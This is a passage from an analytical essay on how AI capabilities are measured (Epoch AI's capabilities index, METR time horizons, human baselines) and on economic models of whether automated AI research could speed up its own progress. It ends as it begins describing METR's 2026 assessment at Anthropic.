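Companies can also train their models for particular tests. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading AI companies had reported in their publications with benchmarks that none of them had. Models appeared 0.12 units more able on the first group, which equals two or three months of progress at the recent rate, but the difference could be due to chance. The need to choose which tests to include is a harder problem to remove. If Epoch AI split one benchmark into two similar halves, that benchmark's results would count roughly twice as much, even though no model had answered a new question. The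 choice of benchmarks therefore still introduces the arbitrary weights that Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to.

### The frontier since GPT-4

The published index uses larger numbers than the paper. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which sets the scale for every other model's score. The table lists some of the models that led the index when they came out.

| Model | Release | Index |
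|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.7 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 140.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 144.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The last figure comes from a later edition of the index than the others. Epoch AI recalculates every score when new results arrive, so older scores can shift by a point or two.

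The best score rose by less than 3 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and by more than 21 in the 15 months from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Ho and colleagues' method dates the acceleration to April 2024 and finds that progress was 1.95 times as fast afterwards. But when they tried the method on invented data in which nothing sped up, it still found an acceleration 38% of the time on average, so the finding alone is only a reason to look further.

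Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four measures. The cause seems to be reasoning models, such as o1, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models brought a sudden jump in scores and have since improved two to three times as fast as other models.

### Scores that rise together

Among today's models, skill at mathematics is a good predictor of skill at programming. Without this kind of relationship, the index would be useless. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means that both benchmarks rank the models in the same order.

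Statisticians can also measure how much of the variation in scores one dimension captures. The first principal component is the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible. If *n* benchmarks all correlate with one another at *r*, this component's share of the variance is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The share is 92.5% for four benchmarks that correlate at 0.9, but it is still 25% for four unrelated ones, so we can't judge a share without knowing how many benchmarks went into it.

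In most of these studies the share is large. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used factor analysis, a related method, on 156 models and ten benchmarks, and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found 90% for 19 models and five benchmarks. He compares this with the 66% that Ilić and Gignac found earlier for 591 models. He also compares it with tests of people, where the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60%, so by this measure language models' abilities look even more one-dimensional than ours.

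Much of this agreement may come from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged five to fifteen, vocabulary and foot size would correlate strongly because both increase with age, even though no single ability produces them. AI models similarly get better at almost everything from one year to the next. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that this inflates the correlation between tests when the models are years apart. A fairer test would compare models released at about the same time.

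Krakauer divided the models into periods and found that one factor explained less once reasoning models arrived. But the last period contained only four models with complete results, which he says is too few to confirm a second factor.

Other studies disagree about the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes work by Burnell and colleagues, who found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, such conflicts arise partly because researchers haven't assembled tests that cover all the relevant abilities. Psychologists needed decades to do that for people, and AI may need a different set of tests. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) also found substantial measurement noise in the scores of more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard, so a small lead may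 reflect how someone ran the test.

### Claudiness

Some of the noise may be a second ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component accounts for about half the variance in the data behind the index. A second component was on the border of statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at long computer tasks, such as doing office work in a simulated company, and bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models.

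Krakauer's second component instead separated school mathematics and short programming exercises from competition mathematics and hard science questions. Among the newest models, he thought it separated long chains of reasoning from broad recall. Each study found a large general component, but the second component seems to depend on which tests and models the researchers include.

The general component has two possible explanations, which the Epoch AI post calls "deep" and "contingent". If the deep explanation is right, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a company that improves that ability improves performance on all of them. If the contingent explanation is right, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and companies pay to improve each one. Either explanation would produce much the same benchmark scores.

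The difference matters for the premise that AI will pass us. If the deep explanation is right, a company that trained a model only to write software might unintentionally make it better at persuasion. If the contingent explanation is right, abilities that nobody pays for could lag for years. The post describes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, because a company that concentrated on programming did not also produce a model that was outstanding at mathematics. It cites companies' spending on specialised training data for particular industries as stronger evidence. But having to train abilities separately may not slow companies down much, since they can afford to work on many at once.

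The correlation may not hold for machines built in another way, because it was found among language models with similar designs and overlapping training data. AlphaGo, which was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, would not have fitted the pattern. A future system that learned mostly by controlling a robot might be good at things that current models find hard and bad at things they find easy. No such system has taken enough of these tests for anyone to check. But people have taken many of them, and people are about as different from language models as any test-takers we have.

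### People on the same tests

*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds nine groups of people to the data, from average adults to committees of experts. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and close to chance on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Many models do well on GPQA but poorly on ARC-AGI.

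A single ability can't produce both results. In Ho and colleagues' formula, a higher C gives a higher expected score on every benchmark with a positive slope, so whichever of a person and a model has the higher C should win at both puzzles and science. When the Policy Lab built a one-dimensional version of the index, it left out eight benchmarks that people find easy. People and machines fit on one line much better without them.

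The lab's main analysis described each test-taker by four abilities: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks) and legacy question answering. Models had surpassed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning. On one version of GPQA, the best model scored 94.6%, experts in the field scored 81.2%, and skilled generalists scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. The lab notes that these tests mostly reward wide recall, so the result is weak evidence of the ability to do science.

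In August 2026 the best models were about as good as skilled generalists at long tasks. They had probably passed average people in fluid intelligence but were still behind experts. If the trend continued in a straight line, models would catch up with experts in the spring of 2027 and with top human performers by mid-2028.

These dates are uncertain because the lab had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and the analysis didn't produce a single answer until the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs average people were still ahead of the best models in fluid intelligence. The apparent human lead in legacy question answering is also uncertain, because nobody has given those old tests to the latest models.

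### How fast the gaps close

The clearest recent example of an uneven profile is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Its small interactive games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. According to the foundation, the best AI model scored 0.5% at release, although models of that generation could already do hours of professional programming. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

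On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. Changing the software around the model raised its score by 37 percentage points, so a model doesn't have a single score even on one test. A fair comparison has to run every model on the same harness. 62.7%, from the standard harness, is therefore the fairer figure to compare with the 0.5%. The 99.9% may be a better guide to what Astra can do when used by a company that builds the best tools for it.

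Everyday work shows a similar change. In one year, AI systems went from doing almost none of the freelance jobs Christiano described acceptably to doing around 40% of them. They still fail at most of these jobs, and a human freelancer with that record would soon run out of clients, even with a strong knowledge of physics.

These cases are evidence against treating any particular gap as permanent, but they don't show that models' abilities are becoming more even. Models also got better at mathematics and programming over the same months, so their abilities may be as uneven as before, only at a higher level. The choice of tests also distorts how uneven models appear. Researchers design new benchmarks around things that models can't yet do, and the Epoch AI post suggests that tests on which the best models score poorly probably attract more attention. Such tests make the gaps look wide at first.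 Later they make it look as though every gap closes, because companies work on the tests that get the most attention. An ability that no benchmark measures could lag for a long time without affecting any score.

### Celsius without a thermometer

Wang's phrase "1,000 times smarter" has no meaning on the capabilities index. GPT-5's score is 1.66 times GPT-4's on the scale in Ho and colleagues' paper, but 1.19 times on the published scale. Epoch AI could equally have set GPT-4 at 1 and GPT-5 at 1,000, which would make GPT-5 "1,000 times" better without it answering one more question correctly. The zero is also arbitrary, and a model with an ability of 0 on the paper's scale would still be expected to get half marks on WinoGrande.

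Temperature in Celsius has the same limits. Water at 20°C isn't twice as hot as water at 10°C, and the ratio changes if we switch to Fahrenheit. But a rise of 20 degrees is twice a rise of 10 on either scale. We can likewise compare differences and rates of change on the index. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards. One of their units is worth about 24 points on the published index, so the rates become roughly 8.4 and 16.4 points a year, and the second is still nearly twice the first. Epoch AI therefore says that the slope means nothing by itself but that a change in the slope indicates faster or slower progress.

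That holds only if equal steps on the index are equal steps in ability. If they aren't, the choice of units can change the curve's shape. Scores of 130, 140 and 150 in successive years suggest steady progress, but on a scale that doubles with every 5 points they become 1, 4 and 16, and progress seems to speed up. Scores of 130, 135 and 145 suggest that progress is speeding up, but if we rank the three models from lowest to highest, they become 1, 2 and 3, which looks steady.

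The size of a step in ability depends on the curve used to relate ability to benchmark scores. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with the logistic function. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of ability and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. If ability were instead proportional to the score, the second rise would be only about 1.65 times the first. Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line that had a floor and a ceiling, and it predicted the scores about equally well, so we can't tell from the data which curve is right.

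The essay concedes that a different curve would barely change the broad trend. Its larger concern is how people design the tests. If progress slowed while new benchmarks covered ever narrower ranges of difficulty, scores on each new test would still rise quickly, and progress might look steady. Distinguishing this from real progress with the index requires assuming that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, merely shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the scores determine only how the models rank. The essay suggests that the acceleration of 2024 might be partly an artefact of how benchmarks changed.

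Epoch AI's comparison of growth rates is therefore better supported than any claim about the true shape of the curve. The index rises roughly in a straight line, or in two straight lines with a bend in 2024. This neither refutes nor supports the claim that intelligence is growing exponentially, because nobody has shown that index points are the right unit for intelligence.

### Measuring in hours

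METR's time horizon avoids some of these problems by measuring ability in a familiar unit, time. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. Models usually succeed at the short tasks and fail at the long ones. METR fits a curve to show how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Task length here means the time skilled people need, and the model itself may finish in minutes.

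METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives GPT-4 a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet an hour and GPT-5 just over three and a half hours. A correction two months later lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that the horizon is growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

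Hours have a true zero, so ratios make sense. On the January figures, GPT-5's horizon is about 61 times as long as GPT-4's, whether measured in minutes or weeks. But that doesn't mean GPT-5 is 61 times as intelligent. The essay on the y-axis points out that if ability were proportional to the horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of a little over five hours, to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress up to Opus 4.5. Hardly anyone who used both models would describe the difference that way.

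The time horizon and the capabilities index mostly tell the same story on different axes. Ho and colleagues found that they could estimate a model's horizon from its ability with the formula

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

This gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, close to METR's own figures, and the fit accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The horizon doubles with each gain of about 5 points on the published index, so a steady climb on the index corresponds to exponential growth in hours. Accurate graphs of nearly the same models can therefore show calm progress if they plot the index, or an explosion if they plot the horizon.

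The hours are more useful to lawmakers because they describe something a model can do. A regulator can understand what it would mean for a model with a horizon of several weeks to take over whole projects from an engineer. But the figure applies to the kind of task that METR tests, and a 12-hour horizon in software is little evidence of how a model would handle 12 hours of nursing or negotiation. Half the attempts also fail at that length, so a company that needs a model to be right nearly every time will have to give it much shorter jobs.

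METR also has too few long tasks to measure the strongest models reliably. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, it needs enough tasks that the model fails, and it regards any value above 16 hours from its current set as unreliable. In May 2026 it put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimated 87 hours by converting the model's gain on the capabilities index into 2.86 doublings from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. That figure assumes that a relationship found among weaker models continues beyond the longest tasks anybody has tested, which is possible but unconfirmed.

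In 2025, Ho and colleagues similarly calculated that if the index kept rising at its recent rate, the best models would have a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a range from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Checking that would require tasks that take a skilled person about four months, and METR would have to pay people to do them, ideally several people for each task. Preparing such a test could take longer than the gap between model generations. Regulators who wanted the result in time would have to commission the tasks well before any model could attempt them.

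## Would AI that improves AI speed up or slow down?

Ho and colleagues forecast a 17-week time horizon by October 2028 by assuming that the capabilities index keeps rising at its recent rate. If AI systems took over improving AI, the index could rise faster or more slowly. Better systems would do more research, but each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

### Proportion and resistance

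In a 2010 article on the singularity, the philosopher David Chalmers based the case for runaway progress on the premise that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, it can build one that is 10% more intelligent again, and after about seven generations intelligence has doubled. This is steady compounding, and progress speeds up only if the generations also get shorter. If each generation takes a year, ten doublings take more than seventy years.

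The computer scientist Toby Walsh objects that doing a task well is different from being able to improve at it. A chess program can beat every human player and still be unable to write a better chess program. But companies are now training AI to do AI research, and for those systems, doing the task is largely the same as improving AI. Walsh's objection therefore narrows the premise without refuting it, since AI has to get better at AI research, whether or not its general intelligence grows.

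Bostrom's version allows for resistance. In his book *Superintelligence*, the rate at which intelligence rises equals "optimisation power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes this as

dI/dt = O/R.

Suppose the system supplies the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, and every doubling takes the same time. But recalcitrance may rise as the easy improvements run out. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and intelligence gains the same amount each year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Benthall shows that the same formula, effort divided by recalcitrance, can therefore describe explosive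 or slow growth, depending on how recalcitrance changes.

He also complains that Bostrom gives no units for these quantities. Economists avoid part of this problem by measuring software instead of intelligence. Benthall treats exponential growth as an explosion, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, "self-sustaining acceleration", in which the growth rate itself rises without any increase in outside inputs such as human researchers or computer chips.

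### Ten doublings

In the economists' model, A stands for the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful work a fixed stock of computers can do with it. If better algorithms let a company run twice as many copies of a model on the same chips, A has doubled. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, count a gain in ability as a doubling too, if it helps AI research as much as doubling the number of copies would. The model says that

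growth rate of A = k × S^λ / A^β,

where S is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth rate. It is lower if they get in one another's way or duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate each time A doubles.

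While people do the research, better software doesn't create more researchers. Once AI does all the research, research effort S grows in proportion to the level of software A. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ because there is more effort, and divides it by 2^β because ideas are harder to find. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. Progress speeds up if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

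The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes 12 months.

| λ | β | r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 8.5 months | 16 days | about 40 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 17 months | 22.6 years | about 900 months |

Software ends up 1,024 times as good in every row, but this takes a little over three years in the first row and 75 years in the last. In the first row, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 41 months. No real program can become infinitely good, so r would have to fall as software approached its physical limits.

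The ratio r shows whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not by how much. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.25, r is still 2, but ten doublings take 62 months instead of 40. Benthall's case of rising recalcitrance corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 2. Its r is 0.5, the same as in the last row, but ten doublings would take 1,023 years.

The length of the first doubling matters too, and 12 months may be far too long an estimate for a company that has just replaced a few thousand researchers with millions of copies of a model. If the first doubling took one month, software in the slowing case in the last row would still become 16 times as good in just over seven months. In a similar example by Eth and Davidson, with r at 0.7, the first doubling takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They think AI improves roughly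 this fast today with the help of extra hardware. AI could therefore outpace legislation even if its progress slowed throughout.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research, because r depends on how much software improves with effort, whether from people or AI. When software improves at a steady rate, r is that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson apply this to computer algorithms in general. The median algorithm for large problems became 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4, though they warn that the assumptions behind this estimate are questionable.

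Their better evidence comes from Epoch AI, which estimated r for several kinds of software. Its central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. It found 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of planning under constraints), 1.6 for the amount of data that programs need to learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. The image recognition figure is the most relevant to modern AI, but it has two weaknesses. Epoch AI measured effort by counting the people who published papers, who may not be the people responsible for the progress. It also measured the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing power needed to run each one.

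Eth and Davidson then adjust their estimate of r upwards. They think the improvements companies make to models after the main training run could double it, and gains in ability that don't show up as lower costs might double it again. Their best guess is that r is between about 1 and 4. Both adjustments are rough, and they had not yet lowered this range to allow for a shortage of computing power.

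In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) made that correction and got a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They put the chance that progress would speed up after full automation at about 60%. The range is too wide to limit the forecast much. With λ at 1 and a first doubling of 12 months, ten doublings would take about two and a half years at the top of the range, a little over six years at the median and nearly 18,000 years at the bottom.

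Davidson and Houlden's own simulation starts faster. They estimate that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. They also assume that r falls as software approaches its limits, which they place between a million-fold and a ten-quadrillion-fold improvement in efficiency. The simulation gives about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress, at the recent rate, in one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten. For comparison, GPT-2, whose writing was mostly incoherent, came out three years before ChatGPT.

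Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't trust its exact numbers. It holds computing power constant, which probably makes progress look too slow, but it also leaves out pauses to understand a new system, check that it is safe or get legal advice. A law that required such pauses would make the first doubling take longer, even if it did not change r.

### When ideas get harder to find

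David Thorstad's main objection to the singularity hypothesis is that research has diminishing returns. The history of other technologies supports him. According to Cunningham and colleagues, industries from farming to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate.

But this shows only that β is above zero. Progress can still speed up if effort grows faster than difficulty. Computer chips have become much harder to improve. Yet Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that each doubling of total research spending on graphics chips between 2006 and 2022 halved the cost of computing about five times. They think the estimate may be too high, because factories also became more efficient through practice and scale. Even so, r can clearly be large despite diminishing returns.

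Thorstad also argues that defenders of the hypothesis have too little evidence for so strong a claim, which requires growth to keep accelerating until AI far surpasses human intelligence. He is right that Chalmers's premise and Bostrom's ratio are not evidence that the acceleration would last that long. The estimates of r are some evidence, but they describe improvements that people have already made. An r of 1.4 in image recognition between 2012 and 2022 doesn't show that r will stay above 1 for ten doublings after AI takes over the research.

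Cunningham and colleagues explain how a spurt of progress could end early. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI is good at improving only one. Even if AI eliminated the computing needed for that process, the total would fall only by half. Some processes also have little room for improvement. Code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. For a few months, such progress could look just like the start of an intelligence explosion.

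A similar limit applies if AI can't do all of a researcher's job. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that can't fully replace one another. Greater efficiency allows more AI work on the tasks that machines can already do, while greater capability shrinks the share that only people can do. Eth and Davidson point out that if that share were 5%, human researchers could spend all their time on those tasks, which would get 20 times as much effort as before. But if every task were essential, further copies of the same AI would then add nothing until it learned to do some of the remaining 5%.

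Benthall looks for resistance to self-improvement in prediction, because planning and hacking both depend on it. A machine can make its calculations more accurate until they are exact, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. But it can't intelligently choose better starting assumptions without evidence, and it has to interact with the outside world to get better evidence. He concludes that a machine could not get very far just by rewriting its own code.

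The first two limits may be a long way off. Eth and Davidson estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood. In early 2025, companies were using close to 10^26 to train their largest models. If the estimate is roughly right, training could become a hundred times more efficient before it matched human learning. Starting assumptions are less of an obstacle than Benthall thinks, because engineers improve them by trying many designs and keeping those that learn well, and an AI could do the same.

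Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, whose strongest point is about data. He argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. In mathematics and programming, a machine can set itself problems and check its own answers, so it can produce some of the data it needs. Self-improvement might therefore speed up in those fields and stall in medicine, where the data come from patients.

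### Faster, better and best possible

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes an early argument by Yudkowsky in which computing speed becomes infinite four years after AI systems take over the research. Yudkowsky assumes that computing speed doubles every two years, and that once AI systems do the research, it doubles every two years of their thinking time. The first doubling takes two years, after which they think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three.

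Hutter calls this a speed explosion and says it need not be an intelligence explosion. If a machine and its whole environment speed up together, nothing changes from the machine's point of view. If only the machine speeds up, it gets fewer observations for each hour of thought, so it can think longer about each one. Its decisions should improve, though perhaps only up to a point. In the economists' model, too, A can double just because copies become faster or cheaper, even if they think no better than before.

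Intelligence may also have a maximum. Hutter helped formalize the goal-based definition of intelligence mathematically, in a version that scores every agent from 0 to 1. AIXI, an ideal agent that no real computer could run, has the top score. Real machines could approach that score but never exceed it.

A maximum matters only if we are near it. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no superintelligence could play it better. Chess also has perfect play, but working it out by brute force would take more computing than anyone could ever do, so there is plenty of room above the best human players. Hutter doubts that people are close to the maximum in general, though he can't rule it out. He adds that a tiny advantage near the top might still decide who wins, as a fraction of a second does in a race.

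He also gives an extreme example of how the choice of units can change a curve's shape. Suppose a chess program's intelligence, I, rises steadily from 0 to the maximum of 1. If we measure it as 1/(1 − I) instead, 0.9 becomes 10, 0.99 becomes 100, and the curve rises toward infinity as the program approaches perfect play.

Hutter thought an intelligence explosion implausible on a fixed stock of computers, even with better algorithms. Later evidence gives some reason to doubt this, though it doesn't prove him wrong. OpenAI found that the computing needed to run an image recognition system at a given level of performance fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017. But researchers were using more and more computers during those years, and they may not have found the better algorithms without the extra computing power.

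### Millions of researchers and the same computers

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. A company with a million artificial researchers might leave most of them waiting for computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how far clever researchers can make up for this shortage.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily thinking can replace computing power. If it is above 1, more thinking can make up for missing computing power, and an explosion is possible if λ is greater than β. If it is below 1, the fixed supply of computers eventually limits progress, however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers could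 then have set off an explosion without AI.

One study used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, as we would expect if computing can replace researchers' work. This analysis gave an elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers of 2.58.

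The second analysis counted experiments instead of raw computing power, on the assumption that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the best current models. Models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing got cheaper. Companies kept paying for experiments anyway. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments contributes nothing.

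So the same data support opposite answers, depending on whether small experiments are good enough. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what they used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. A different fixed fraction would not change either elasticity, but a fraction that rose or fell over the decade could change both. The second estimate depends especially on this assumption, which also implies that the number of large experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development computing for experiments and 10% for the final training of its products.

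Eth and Davidson expect artificial researchers to find ways around a shortage of computing power. With better software, an experiment of a given size needs less computing power, so the same computers can run more experiments. Researchers can also extrapolate from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. And researchers with plenty of time to think could catch mistakes before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear.

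The reply that better software lets a company run more experiments works only if the experiments stay the same size. If useful experiments have to grow along with the best models, better software makes both more powerful, but the company can still run only as many large experiments as before. Extrapolating from small models is the more promising reply, but it has to keep working for new kinds of AI, whose behaviour at large scale may differ from anything researchers have seen at small scale.

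Whitfill and Wu's two results fall on either side of an elasticity of 1. At exactly 1, an explosion requires λ times thinking's share of research costs to exceed β. Forethought puts this share at 70% for research in general, because about 70% of American research spending goes on labour. Multiplying the 1.4 for image recognition by 70% gives 0.98, just below the threshold of 1 above which progress speeds up. The share may be lower in AI. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model, which would reduce the 1.4 to 0.47. These calculations are crude because they assume that researchers and computing power grew at about the same pace over the period in which the 1.4 was measured. But they show that the answer depends heavily on thinking's share of costs, which companies could publish.

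### Not yet self-sustaining

Contrary to Good's "unquestionably", Cunningham and colleagues show that even full automation of AI research would not guarantee an intelligence explosion. Ideas might get harder to find too quickly, or the process might run into a bottleneck. They divide the feedback into three steps: more research makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. Each step has an elasticity, the percentage change in the result for a 1% change in the cause. Progress keeps accelerating on its own if the three elasticities multiply to more than 1.

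For the first step, they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which gives a value of 1. For the second step, Epoch AI's data imply that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the capabilities index. The feedback therefore sustains itself if 4.5 more points double research effort, or roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

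They had almost no direct evidence about the third step, so they made a rough estimate. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive in early 2026, up from no clear benefit in early 2025. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the feedback was not yet strong enough. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive.

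Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes only the work people do. If researchers account for a third of research costs, a fourfold gain in their work raises total research effort by only about 3% per point. Both corrections suggest the feedback is weaker.

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about threefold to tenfold a year. With the tenfold estimate and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the 9% is enough. The conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining therefore depends partly on choosing the lower estimate. Cunningham and colleagues say the calculation is very rough, and they think the benefit of each extra point is probably rising.

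Even self-sustaining acceleration might be limited to a few abilities. AI may become extremely good at making algorithms more efficient, because a program can check the results immediately, but not get much better at work that is harder to check. Mathematics and software would then advance quickly while most other work changed slowly, unless the faster research also produced systems that learned new jobs easily.

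Revenue could counteract this, because more capable models earn more money, which pays for more chips and eases the shortage of computing power. This takes longer than changing software, because companies have to build data centres and find electricity for them. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States. Still, the world's stock of AI chips has been growing more than threefold a year, so AI could keep improving quickly even if r is below 1.

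### Measurements that would decide it

A company can speed up AI progress by buying more chips, so rapid progress alone would not show that AI had begun to drive its own improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a reproduction number for AI, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. If it is above 1, each improvement leads to further improvements that more than make up for the growing difficulty of research. The number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, just as an epidemic can be spreading while there are still few cases. A regulator who watched only the capabilities index could therefore miss the change.

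The most useful measurement would be r for current AI models. Calculating it requires the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort inside the leading companies. Outsiders can estimate the growth in efficiency only if they know how much computing power went into each model, and their figures for that have been uncertain since 2024. To measure the growth in research effort, they would need companies to publish how much of their research budget goes on people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

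An experiment could settle which of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, 2.58 or −0.10, is closer to the truth. A company could give randomly chosen teams extra researchers, extra computing power or both, and compare what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues admit that this would be expensive. They suggest using AI workers instead of extra people or, more cheaply still, asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both. If doubling the staff alone hardly helped, an explosion driven only by software would be unlikely.

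Companies could also test the strength of the third step. When a new model comes out, they could assign it at random to half their research teams while the rest kept the old one. If the new model scored two points higher on the index, the teams using it would need to achieve about a third more for the feedback to sustain itself, on Cunningham and colleagues' main assumptions. Companies should count completed research projects rather than lines of code, because teams that write code faster may only end up waiting for experiments instead.

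Companies probably have many of these figures in their accounts and project records. But Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for their own research. Without it, outsiders can't tell how much of the research effort comes from machines.

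## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let a small team from METR study internal data that AI companies normally keep private. The team spent 11 weeks on the data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The report is the best public evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up its own development. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

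### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's account of what its team saw. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient its algorithms had become, and figures on training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees on a wide range of subjects, though not the most sensitive ones, and Anthropic withheld information in a few cases.

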